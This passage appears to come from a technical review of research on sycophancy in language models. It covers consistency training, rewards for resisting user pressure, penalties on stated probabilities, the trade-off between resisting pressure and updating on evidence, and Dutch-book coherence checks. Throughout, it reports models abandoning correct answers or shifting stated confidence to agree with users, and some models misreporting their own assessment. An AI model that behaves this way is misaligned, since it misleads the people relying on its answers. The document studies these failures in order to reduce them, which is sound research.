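*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tried two more internal targets. One is the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The other is the activity inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The researchers measured how much a user's suggestion raised a model's chance of picking the suggested answer, and how much of this effect remained after training. They also used an older set of sycophancy questions from Anthropic, on which a model with no sycophancy would score 50%. The figures are averages over five models.

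| What training matches | Effect of a suggestion that remained | Score on Anthropic's questions (90% before training) |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the response (BCT) | 78% | 78% |
| Activity passed between layers (ACT) | 4% | 80% |
| Feed-forward activity | 19% | 84% |
| Attention weights | 2% | 84% |

The three internal methods almost eliminated the kind of sycophancy they were trained on but had little effect on Anthropic's questions. BCT's average on those questions is misleading because most of the improvement came from Gemma 3 27B, whose score fell from 92% to 46%. The other four models averaged 90% before training and 88% after.

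The methods rank differently in other experiments. BCT and ACT were about equally good in Irpan and colleagues' tests. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two models with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching on the same data. For Gemma 2 2B, BCT and rate matching removed at least three-quarters of the effect of wrong hints, while ACT and attention matching removed about half. For Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching removed nearly all of the effect and BCT removed the least. Developers therefore have to compare the methods on their own model rather than rely on a published ranking.

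Gupta and colleagues also found that how well these methods work depends on where the pressure appears. They placed every training hint before the question. When they moved the hints to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the effect, and BCT made Llama more susceptible than it had been before training. Rate matching on Llama depended least on position. Dependence on position is a serious limitation for conversations, because an objection such as "Are you sure?" comes at the end. ACT is especially limited there because its loss covers only the tokens after the pressure, and almost none follow a final objection.

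Gautam and colleagues saw a similar failure in longer conversations. They tried to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm while a user rejected its answers for up to 20 turns. Matching internal activity made distressed-sounding responses more common than before training, whereas BCT almost eliminated them. The clean prompt contained only the original question, so most of the conversation had no counterpart to match. When objections come after an answer, matching the response seems safer than matching internal activity, as long as the training examples also put the pressure after the answer.

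Training does not seem to remove the mechanism that makes models follow cues. Gupta and colleagues examined a small group of attention heads, the network components that carry information from one token to another. Before training, these heads had transmitted the influence of hints to the model's answer. After training, resetting them to their activity on the prompt without the hint corrected 60–91% of the errors that hints still caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

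### Rewarding resistance and use of evidence separately

A model can satisfy all of these methods by ignoring everything a user adds to the question. To prevent this, Mohsin and colleagues built a training set of 800 groups of prompts, divided equally among mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. For each question, a language model wrote two opposing positions and a passage of evidence for each. A model then answered the question once with each passage, without pressure, and these two answers served as neutral references. The researchers kept a question only if a small classifier judged that the two references contradicted each other.

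The simulated user always defends the first position, at three levels of authority. On universal basic income, for example, the user is a student who feels that it would reduce poverty, an economist who believes it would, or a Nobel laureate who is absolutely certain. Pairing each level with each of the two passages gives six prompts. In three of them the evidence contradicts the user, so the model scores badly if it always agrees with the user or gives the same answer regardless of the evidence.

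The model writes four responses to each prompt, and the classifier estimates whether each one follows from the matching reference or contradicts it. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | How it is calculated | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Reward for not contradicting the reference | Changing position because of the user's authority |
| Context fidelity | Reward for following from the reference | Ignoring the evidence |
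| Position consistency | When the evidence contradicts the user, reward for following from the reference minus a penalty for contradicting it | Neutral replies that take neither side |
| Agreement penalty | Penalty for hedging phrases and for following from the user's opinion | Vague agreement with everyone |
| Factual correctness | In mathematics and physics, a second reward for following from the reference | Factual errors, provided the reference is right |

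The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with one term removed at a time. Without the pressure term, the difference between responses to the student and the Nobel laureate rose from 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the agreement penalty, the score for hedging and agreement rose from 0 to 0.29.

Before reinforcement learning, a warm-up phase fine-tunes the model on the answers it gives without pressure. In an early attempt at reinforcement learning, the model drifted into short, hedged replies that all earned similar rewards, so it had nothing to learn from. The warm-up helped prevent this, but by itself it made Llama 3.1 more sensitive to pressure. On factual questions, the difference between low and high pressure rose from 0.030 to 0.143 after the warm-up, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.031, about where it started. On opinion questions, the full procedure reduced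 the difference from 0.068 to 0.031.

On questions held back from training, most models already kept their position under pressure. Averaged over seven models, the share of responses in which the model kept its position rose after training from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. Mohsin and colleagues also report that the models made better use of evidence, but this is hard to interpret because they describe a high score on one of their two measures as good in one place and as a sign of ignoring the evidence in another.

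The clearest gains came on SycophancyEval, a test by other researchers in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. The training data contained no prompts of this kind, yet after training all five models adopted the wrong answer 16 or 17 percentage points less often. Llama 3.1 8B went from 71.5% to 55.0% and Mistral 7B from 80.3% to 64.1%. Every model still adopted the wrong answer more than half the time. Even before training, the models rarely gave way when asked "Are you sure?", so there was little room for improvement.

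### A penalty for stated probabilities

Most of this work trains answers, and a model that keeps its answer can still change its stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models with short remarks that conveyed criticism, approval or irrelevance. The remarks consistently raised stated confidence and weakened its relationship to the models' internal probabilities. A developer who wants steady probabilities should therefore train them directly, with a penalty such as

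penalty = (log-odds of the report under pressure − log-odds of the neutral reference)²

In the importer example, the neutral reference is 0.70, or 0.85 in log-odds. The penalty for each report after "Are you sure?" is then:

| Report under pressure | Log-odds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.41 | 1.57 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.82 |

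The penalty applies whether the probability rises or falls, so a model cannot avoid it by becoming more confident when a user doubts it. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 receives a penalty of 2.7, about a hundred times the penalty for a fall from 0.55 to 0.51. As with the excess shift, the developer has to cap extreme reports.

A stated probability is text, so the developer cannot adjust it directly. One solution is to use the negative of the penalty as a reward in reinforcement learning. Another is to adapt the loss from *ConfTuner*, which covers all 101 possible confidence tokens at once:

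sum over i of (probability of token i under pressure) × (log-odds of i/100 − log-odds of the neutral reference)²

If the model's reports vary from one attempt to the next, this average equals the squared gap between their mean log-odds and the reference, plus the variance of those log-odds. The penalty therefore also trains the model to give the same number every time. A developer who wants to remove only the effect of pressure could adapt an extension of rate matching that Imran and colleagues describe. It compares how often the reports fall at or below every possible threshold with and without pressure. Its penalty is zero when the two distributions are the same, however wide they are.

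The reference has to stay fixed while the model learns to match it. If training could change both reports, the model could reduce the penalty to zero by stating 50% for every question. A frozen copy of the original model prevents this, but it also preserves the original model's calibration. Where outcomes are available, the developer can instead train on

loss = (neutral report − outcome)² + λ × penalty

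where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The Brier score trains the neutral report, and the penalty pulls the pressured report towards it without moving the neutral one. The outcome never enters the training of the pressured report directly, so the model gets no reward for treating objections as a sign of error, even if users object more often to wrong answers.

A reward for probabilities should not include Mohsin and colleagues' penalty for hedging. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an honest report is close to 50%, and penalizing noncommittal language would push the model to exaggerate its confidence.

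### When the reference is wrong

Consistency training copies any errors in the reference. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, for an expected Brier score of 0.33. If a bare objection lowers the probability to 0.75, the score improves to 0.26, although the objection contained no evidence. Training the model to keep giving 0.90 removes this accidental correction. It makes sense to calibrate the neutral reports first, or at the same time, so that the training does not reinforce overconfidence.

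Training a model to match its clean answers also preserves its mistakes. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, 239 of the 1,213 hints named the correct option. On 144 of those questions, Gemma's clean answer was wrong, so BCT taught it to reject a correct suggestion and repeat its mistake. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume the model behaves well on clean prompts. A developer could discard examples where the clean answer is wrong, but this requires knowing the right answers, and the method's main attraction was that it didn't need them.

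Consistency training can make a sycophantic model more sycophantic. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first fine-tuned models on mathematics problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. Many of the resulting models also confirmed wrong answers. Applying ACT to these models raised the rate of sycophancy by a further 18.8 percentage points on average, and only 10% of the ACT runs reduced it. BCT raised the rate by 10.0 points, but the results varied so much between runs that the increase could be due to chance. Africa and Mani think sycophancy rose because these models were often sycophantic on the clean prompts too, so the references contained the fault that training was supposed to remove.

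The danger seems smaller for a typical chatbot. Africa and Mani also compared base versions of Llama 3.1 with versions that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to behave as an assistant. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models and barely changed it in the instruction-tuned ones. They recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

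### Deciding what counts as pressure

The developer decides which parts of a conversation the model should disregard, and can mistake evidence for pressure. If a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees with the model's 0.70, the model should report 0.50. The penalty above would be 0.72 for this correct update, the same as for dropping to 0.50 after "Are you sure?". Mohsin and colleagues treat an economist's opinion about economic policy as pure pressure, although it probably carries at least some information.

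Gupta and colleagues found that correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones after training, an early sign that the models had become less responsive to evidence. The hints in the training data were right about 20% of the time, no better than picking one of four options at random, so the models had little reason to learn anything except to discount all hints.

When the developer knows how reliable a user is, the penalty can allow for it:

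penalty = (log-odds after the user's message − log-odds of the neutral reference − ln(likelihood ratio of the message))²

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and the penalty is the square of any shift beyond what that ratio justifies. The ratio is 1 for bare insistence, which gives the original penalty, and 0.3/0.7 for disagreement from the user who is right 70% of the time. In practice, this requires simulated conversations, where the developer can set how often each user is right.

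The neutral reference also affects what the model learns to disregard. If the reference comes from the first turn, the penalty discourages the model from correcting mistakes it finds when an objection makes it check its work. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses two baselines without pressure: one in which the user only asks for a final answer, and one in which the user first adds a neutral line, "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening". A developer could use a similar line to obtain the reference.

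Finally, training on a single form of pressure may not prepare a model for others. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compared a standard pressure script with 12 new versions from two writers. On average, three small models gave way 13 to 29 percentage points less often under the new versions than under the standard script. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the rate ranged from 22 points below the standard script to 8 points above it, depending on the version. A developer should therefore train on objections from several writers and keep other writers' objections for testing.

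## Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

A model that has learned to keep its answer when users object may also keep it when the users are right. Mohsin and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding models separately for resisting pressure and for using evidence. Three other 2026 studies measured the problem directly, and all three found that efforts to make models resist pressure often made them less willing to accept a correction too. The studies differ on how far developers can separate the two behaviours and on what happens inside a model when it gives in to pressure.

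### The same objection from reliable and unreliable sources

One group of researchers describes yielding to pressure as a failure of "internal incentive-compatibility", by analogy with payment schemes that reward honest reports. A model's report should not depend on anything in the conversation that only makes one answer more welcome than another.

One benchmark gives the model a "Bayesian witness", a source of stated reliability that disagrees with the model's answer, so Bayes' rule gives the correct probability. Only the stated reliability determines whether the disagreement is evidence, so a model cannot pass by learning which phrases sound pushy. The resistance score is the share of cases in which the model keeps its answer under pressure alone, and the updating score is the share in which it follows reliable evidence.

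| Method | Resistance | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Steering (adding a fixed anti-sycophancy direction to the internal activity) | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuning only to resist | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Two-pass method | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-pass method, restricted to 16 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Single-pass version | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Fine-tuning a model only to resist pressure produced one that almost never changed its answer. Keeping its answer was the right response in every training example, because none contained evidence worth following. The model also resisted forms of pressure it had not seen in training, so a developer who tested only resistance would have called the training a success.

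The two-pass method runs the model once on the conversation as written and once on a version with the pressure neutralised and the evidence left in. Software then copies the activity in the late layers of the neutral run into the same layers of the original run, and the model continues from there to produce its answer.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because copying all of this activity comes close to giving the neutral run's answer, and a developer who can write the neutral version could simply use that answer. The researchers call the result an upper bound, not a finished solution. The restricted version is more informative because it changes only 16 dimensions of the activity and still scores about 0.9 on both measures. Much of the effect of pressure on the answer must therefore pass through a small part of the network's activity.

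The method also worked when the prompt described reliability in words, such as "correct on 8 of its last 10 calibration questions". When the researchers added a label that contradicted this track record, the restricted version still followed the track record in at least 90% of cases.

Without the full method, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave way to an insistent user on 58–90% of the "Are you sure?" questions from SycophancyEval. The method reduced this to zero. Copying activity from a different question left resistance at only 0.33–0.38, so disrupting the network is not enough. In another test, models that had answered wrongly received a reliable correction while the user pushed a different wrong answer. The method raised acceptance of the correction from 62% to 84% for Qwen, from 57% to 68% for Mistral and from 73% to 87% for Llama.

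In ordinary use, nobody writes a neutral version of each conversation. The single-pass version replaces the neutral run with a small trained module. Its resistance of 0.73 is therefore a better guide to what a deployed system could achieve, though it was measured on only 50 cases.

The scores count answers, so a model can earn full marks if its final probability is on the right side of one half. The researchers also found activity in the models that controls stated confidence, and changing that activity had little effect on the answers. They did not work out when a model should add a caveat, and their models added too many. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the method may not work the same way on frontier systems.

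### Training against pressure, for updating, or for both

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tested more ordinary training on four small open models. Each model answered a question and then received a second message. If its answer was right, the user said "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and asked whether the model was sure. If its answer was wrong, the second message was a reference note supporting the right answer. Yielding is the share of right answers the model abandoned, and updating is the share of wrong answers it corrected. In another condition, the same note began with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim.

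| Model before training | Yielding | Updating from a reference note | Updating from the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models made less use of the evidence when it seemed to come from the user. Giving it somewhat less weight is reasonable, because a reference note has probably been checked more than a user's recollection. But a worked solution to a mathematics problem supports its answer equally well whoever supplies it, since the model can check the steps. Llama 3.1 updated almost equally on these solutions whether they seemed to come from a reference note or from the user (79.8% and 77.8%), while Gemma's updating fell from 75.9% to 51.9%. The models therefore gave too little weight to sound arguments from users, even though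 they often gave way when a user merely asserted an answer.

The researchers then trained each model on pairs of better and worse responses. One training set taught it to keep correct answers under pressure, another taught it to accept evidence, and a third combined the two sets. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

| Training | Test questions | Yielding | Updating from a note | Updating from the user's claim |
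|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against pressure | Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| | Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | True-or-false claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| | Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Both | Common misconceptions | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| | Obscure facts | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| | True-or-false claims | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| | Mathematics | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

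On true-or-false claims, training against pressure cut yielding to pressure by 33 points, but it also cut updating on evidence by about 50 points. On obscure facts, the same kind of training reduced yielding and increased updating. The format of the questions may explain part of this difference. A true-or-false claim has only one alternative answer, so a model that learns to reject that answer under pressure will also reject it when a note supports it. With obscure facts, the wrong name a user pushes differs from the right name in the note, so a model can learn to reject the first and still accept the second.

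Across the four models and four sets of questions, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but updating got worse on at least one measure in nine of those 12. All four failures were with Qwen3 8B, which had seldom yielded before training and yielded more afterwards. Training for updating succeeded in 13 cases but increased yielding in seven of them. On mathematics, for example, it raised Llama 3.1's updating from notes by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7. Training on both goals reduced yielding and improved at least one measure of updating in ten of the 16 cases.

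The notes in this experiment always supported the right answer, so a model that followed every note would get a perfect updating score. The witness benchmark is stricter because it also includes sources the model should not follow.

To look for an explanation of the trade-off, the researchers ranked the models' neurons by how much each one shifted the balance between the right and the wrong answer, once under pressure and once when the model received evidence. Between 38% and 90% of the top 50 neurons were the same in both rankings, far more than chance would produce. The average changes in internal activity under pressure and with evidence also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

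These figures probably overstate how much yielding and updating have in common. The researchers measured both changes against a conversation with no second message, so part of the overlap may reflect activity that any second message would produce. A neutral second message would have been a better baseline. When they removed the shared part of the two directions before steering the models, ten of 36 settings improved updating on both measures without increasing yielding, up from five.

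### Frontier models and the weights behind yielding

Shapira and colleagues found the same link between yielding and updating in frontier models. Claude Opus 5 gave way to users far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also followed trustworthy sources far less often (27% against 98%). Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone. But the conflicting answer was right on half of the questions, those the model had first got wrong, so always switching and never switching would both leave a model with half of its answers right. Which model weighs sources better depends on how confident each was beforehand, which the comparison did not measure because it counted only answers.

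The models did take some account of reliability. They followed a source more often when told in the prompt that it was right 90% of the time than when told 50% or 20%. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. But the same unsupported claim moved models more when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another unnamed person.

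Models yielded to pressure about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. Shapira and colleagues checked that the models understood who would see the answer by adding a second decision whose best choice depended on whether the user would see it. The result is evidence against the explanation that models yield to flatter a particular audience. Training on human approval could still have created a habit of agreeing that persists when nobody is there to approve.

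The researchers next tried to reduce sycophancy with instructions and, in open models, with steering. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet models also followed reliable sources less often. The drop in how often models followed the user correlated with the drop in how often they followed the sources, at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones. Instructions can also lower accuracy. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to avoid being overly agreeable reduced its rate of yielding on one set of questions from 57.4% to 21.8%, but its accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell from 57.0% to 35.9%.

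A correlation doesn't show that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence share a mechanism, so Shapira and colleagues tested this by removing weights from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would suppress sycophantic responses. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and set 1,000 of the others to zero, about one in ten million. They chose these weights using examples that contained no claims from reliable sources.

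Llama's yielding fell from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions, and from 84.7% to 48.6% when a user challenged an answer it had already given. Most of its other abilities barely changed, and deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect on yielding. But both models became less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it asserted.

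| Model | Claim | Before deletion | After deletion | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| | Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong answer from the user | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| | Right answer from a reliable source | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

In Llama, the deletion harmed useful updating more than it reduced sycophancy, whereas in Qwen the reverse was true. The weights behind the two behaviors therefore overlap only partly. Another selection, using examples with reliable sources and no user claims, also overlapped partly with the sycophancy set, which contained 30% of the selected weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama. For comparison, repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, and a selection based on factual recall gave about 1%.

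### How firm the trade-off is

The losses in updating seem to come largely from interventions that target only yielding. These interventions don't help the model distinguish good objections from bad ones, and because yielding and updating share components, reducing one tends to weaken the other. The conversation usually contains the information needed to tell good objections from bad. In the witness experiment, once the researchers had neutralised the effect of pressure, the models followed reliable sources and disregarded unreliable ones without further training.

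*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* found that the obvious remedy, training on both goals, often helped. The witness researchers were less satisfied with it, because fine-tuning this way could match their method on familiar prompts only if the training data spelled out the right response to each kind of message. The model also showed signs of memorising the templates. A developer would therefore need to vary the wording of objections independently of their reliability, and test the model on unseen wordings and descriptions of reliability.

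None of these experiments shows that a model's stated probability moves by the right amount. A model can switch answers in exactly the right cases and still state a probability of 0.95 where 0.60 is correct. Atwell and colleagues' *BASIL* tries to measure whether the size of the change is right.

### Does the model keep a belief that its report betrays?

The witness researchers describe yielding as misreporting, in which the model still has its own assessment after the user objects and pressure distorts only the report. Shapira and colleagues see yielding as ordinary updating that gives the user's assertion too much weight, so there may be no undistorted assessment left to report.

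The timing of the change inside the network offers some support for misreporting. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared models' internal processing of questions with and without a user's wrong opinion. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two runs barely differed in the early and middle layers. The preference began to shift from the right answer towards the user's around layer 19, and the difference between the runs peaked around layer 23. It looks as if the model worked out an answer and then overrode it. However, early layers often contain no readable answer, so the lack of a difference there is weak evidence that the model had one. A justified correction might also take effect only in the late layers. Repeating the measurement with a reliable source in place of the user would show whether the late shift happens only when the model yields to pressure.

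The two-pass method's perfect score is weaker support than it seems, because the method takes the undistorted answer from a separate run on a neutral prompt instead of recovering it from the pressured run. The single-pass version, which uses the pressured run alone, resisted pressure only 73% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to information from the neutral run, but they have not shown that the pressured run lacks this information.

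Other work suggests that a model's internal beliefs may not stay fixed during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify from the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B whether an answer to a yes-or-no question was true. They then gave the model conversations in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness or claimed spiritual powers. The classifier still worked for basic science questions, but for questions on the topic of the conversation it labeled false answers as true and true answers as false. When the conversation was a debate between two chatbots, the internal representation flipped back and forth as the model took each side.

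Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play rather than a change of belief. The changes were much smaller after a story that was plainly fiction, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change in any of the conversations. These dialogues differ greatly from a simple "Are you sure?", and the researchers tested only a few of them. Still, a developer who used such a classifier to find out what a model "really" thinks after a long argument could reach the opposite of the correct conclusion.

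The mechanism may also differ from model to model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained classifiers to detect when a model had given in about a fact, then tested them on cases where it had given in about an opinion. The AUROC was 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B, where the two kinds of yielding looked much the same, but only 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An explanation of how one model gives in on factual questions may therefore not apply to another model, or even to the same model on matters of opinion.

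On balance, the evidence suggests that much of the yielding on factual questions happens because models give too much weight to what they are told. This explains the shared weights, why models follow outside sources as well as users, and why the private grader didn't change their answers. Some misreporting may also occur, since *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* showed that a model's stated confidence can differ from its internal signal of accuracy.

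### What elicitation theory needs from a model

Proofs about scoring rules usually describe a forecaster who thinks an event has probability p and chooses to report q. If pressure changes only what a model reports, the model still has something like p that is separate from q. A developer could look for p in the model's internal activity, or by asking the same question without pressure, and train the model to report it. If the model instead yields because it gives the user's objection too much weight as evidence, p itself has changed, and rewarding the model for honesty would not restore the earlier value.

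One way to define p for a language model uses its answers alone. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is now a claim and not a probability, and add up the probabilities of all the ways it could agree and all the ways it could disagree. The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then

credence = probability of agreeing ÷ (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

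Suppose a model asked whether the shipment needs a licence has a 56% chance of answering yes, a 24% chance of answering no and a 20% chance of avoiding the question. Hofweber and colleagues' formula divides the chance of yes by the combined chance of yes or no, which gives a credence of 0.56/0.80, or 0.70. If the importer then asks "Are you sure?" and yes and no become equally likely, the formula gives 0.50. By this definition the model's belief has changed, and it no longer holds a credence of 0.70 that its answer could misreport. But Hofweber and colleagues say that the formula captures only revealed belief and fails for a model that can lie, so it cannot show whether a model that yields is misreporting.

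They also argue that an internal state counts as a belief only if its purpose is to be true. A model trained only to predict text would have no beliefs in this sense, while one fine-tuned for truthfulness might. They acknowledge the objection, relevant to sycophancy, that human feedback may tie the model's internal states to what the raters believe rather than to what is true.

A proper scoring rule can work as a training reward even if the model has no belief separate from its report. The report that scores best is the rate at which such claims turn out true, given everything in the conversation, and this rate doesn't depend on the model having beliefs. But the developer can no longer assume that the model already knows the right probability and needs only an incentive to state it. Training then has to teach the model how much weight each source deserves, which requires conversations with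 sources of known and varied reliability.

A training experiment could help determine whether models yield to users because they give users' opinions the wrong weight as evidence, or because pressure separately distorts the probabilities they report. A developer could train a model to weigh experts, documents and search results by their reliability, using no examples in which a user states an opinion. If the first explanation is right, the model should also become better at judging what users tell it. If the second is right, it should still yield to users about as often as before.

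## Checking probabilities for guaranteed losses

A developer can find some errors in a model's probabilities by comparing its answers to related questions, without knowing how reliable its sources are or how any question turned out. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a shipment needs a licence and, in a separate conversation, a 40% probability that it doesn't. The two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong whatever customs law requires.

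### De Finetti's theorem

One way to measure such a contradiction is to treat each stated probability as a price. A one-unit bet on an event with stated probability p costs p and pays 1 if the event happens. A bettor can also bet against the event, receiving p and paying out 1 if it happens. In the example, the bettor bets half a unit against each claim, receiving 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 and paying out 0.50, because exactly one of the claims is true. The profit is 0.05 whether or not the shipment needs a licence. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

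Probabilities are coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that the probabilities someone states for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. The proof that coherence rules out a Dutch book is short. If some distribution agrees with all the stated probabilities, every bet priced at them has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of those bets. A combination that averages zero cannot make money in every outcome.

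The other half is that every incoherent set of probabilities has a Dutch book against it. It follows, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, that if no Dutch book exists against a model's answers, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent.

A bookmaker who quoted contradictory prices would lose money and could correct them after the first few bets. A language model that answers in separate conversations doesn't see the probabilities it gave earlier and has no money to lose. The profit a bettor could make from those probabilities only measures how much they contradict each other, unless a developer trains the model on it.

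### Finding the most profitable bets

A linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity within linear limits, can find the best Dutch book:

guaranteed profit = maximum over stakes b of the minimum over outcomes j of [sum over i of bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The stake bᵢ is negative for a bet against the event. The sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1, so the result is the profit per unit staked. Without this cap, the bettor could keep doubling every bet and the profit would have no limit.

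*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The probabilities of the two parts add up to only 0.7833, so the bettor bets a third of a unit on each part and the same amount against the whole.

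| Return | Bet on −1 to 0 | Bet on 0 to 1 | Bet against −1 to 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | +0.2000 | −0.1278 | −0.0611 | +0.011 |
| Between 0 and 1 | −0.1333 | +0.2056 | −0.0611 | +0.011 |
| Anything else | −0.1333 | −0.1278 | +0.2722 | +0.011 |

The guaranteed profit also equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. By the minimax theorem, the bettor can guarantee the same profit whether they choose their bets before or after an opponent picks a coherent set. Against a known set, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability in that set. The opponent therefore picks the set that makes this largest gap as small as possible. In the example, raising both parts by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 makes the three figures coherent.

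The program is quick to solve when there are few possible outcomes, but 20 unrelated yes-or-no events have over a million possible combinations of outcomes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) therefore limits the bettor to a few related claims at a time. This keeps the calculation manageable but can miss contradictions that appear only across a larger set of claims.

### How incoherent current models are

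Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models to forecast next-day returns for 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date in late 2025. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. The researchers divided the next return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1, and asked about all 14 events that combine one, two or three of these ranges. They put each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

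GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199. Making Mistral's 14 probabilities coherent would typically require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The researchers asked for four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

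The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had a statistically significant difference in coherence, and only 32 had one in Brier score. The rankings by coherence and by Brier score nearly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A stronger model may be better at both, so this doesn't show that coherence makes a model accurate. Some models may also have seen the actual returns in training, and memorising them would improve both scores.

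Random variation does not explain the contradictions in GPT-OSS-120B's answers. When asked each question five times, the model gave the same answer every time for 95% of questions, and averaging the five answers reduced incoherence only modestly. But when one prompt listed all 14 events, incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. The model can apply the rules of probability more reliably when it sees related questions together than when it sees them one at a time. A developer who tests coherence by asking all the questions in one prompt would therefore miss contradictions that users encounter in separate conversations.

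The model's answers were more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range. They were less coherent when the model was told to count these frequencies itself, or when the prompt included a relevant news headline.

In another experiment, the researchers added a remark from the user to each question. Most of the seven remarks significantly increased incoherence, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from the remarks that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%" and that the user felt optimistic about the stock. Even remarks about a phone battery at 70% or a morning coffee had a significant effect.

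A number in a remark can make a model's probabilities incoherent by pulling every answer towards it. Suppose a model would give 0.30 to an event and 0.70 to its opposite. If it moves each answer halfway towards 70%, it reports 0.50 and 0.70, and a bettor can make a sure 0.10 per unit staked. When the 70% is the user's gut feeling, it is debatable whether the model is at fault. The user gave 70% to both the event and its opposite, so a model that gave the user's view a little weight in each conversation would contradict itself as a result. This defence does not apply when the 70% is a phone's battery level, which is not evidence about the event.

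### Selected checks and complete ones

An earlier approach tests particular rules of probability instead of searching for every possible Dutch book. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used ten rules to test 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how strongly violations of some of these rules correlated with the models' Brier scores. A positive correlation means less consistent models were less accurate.

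| Check | Rule | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
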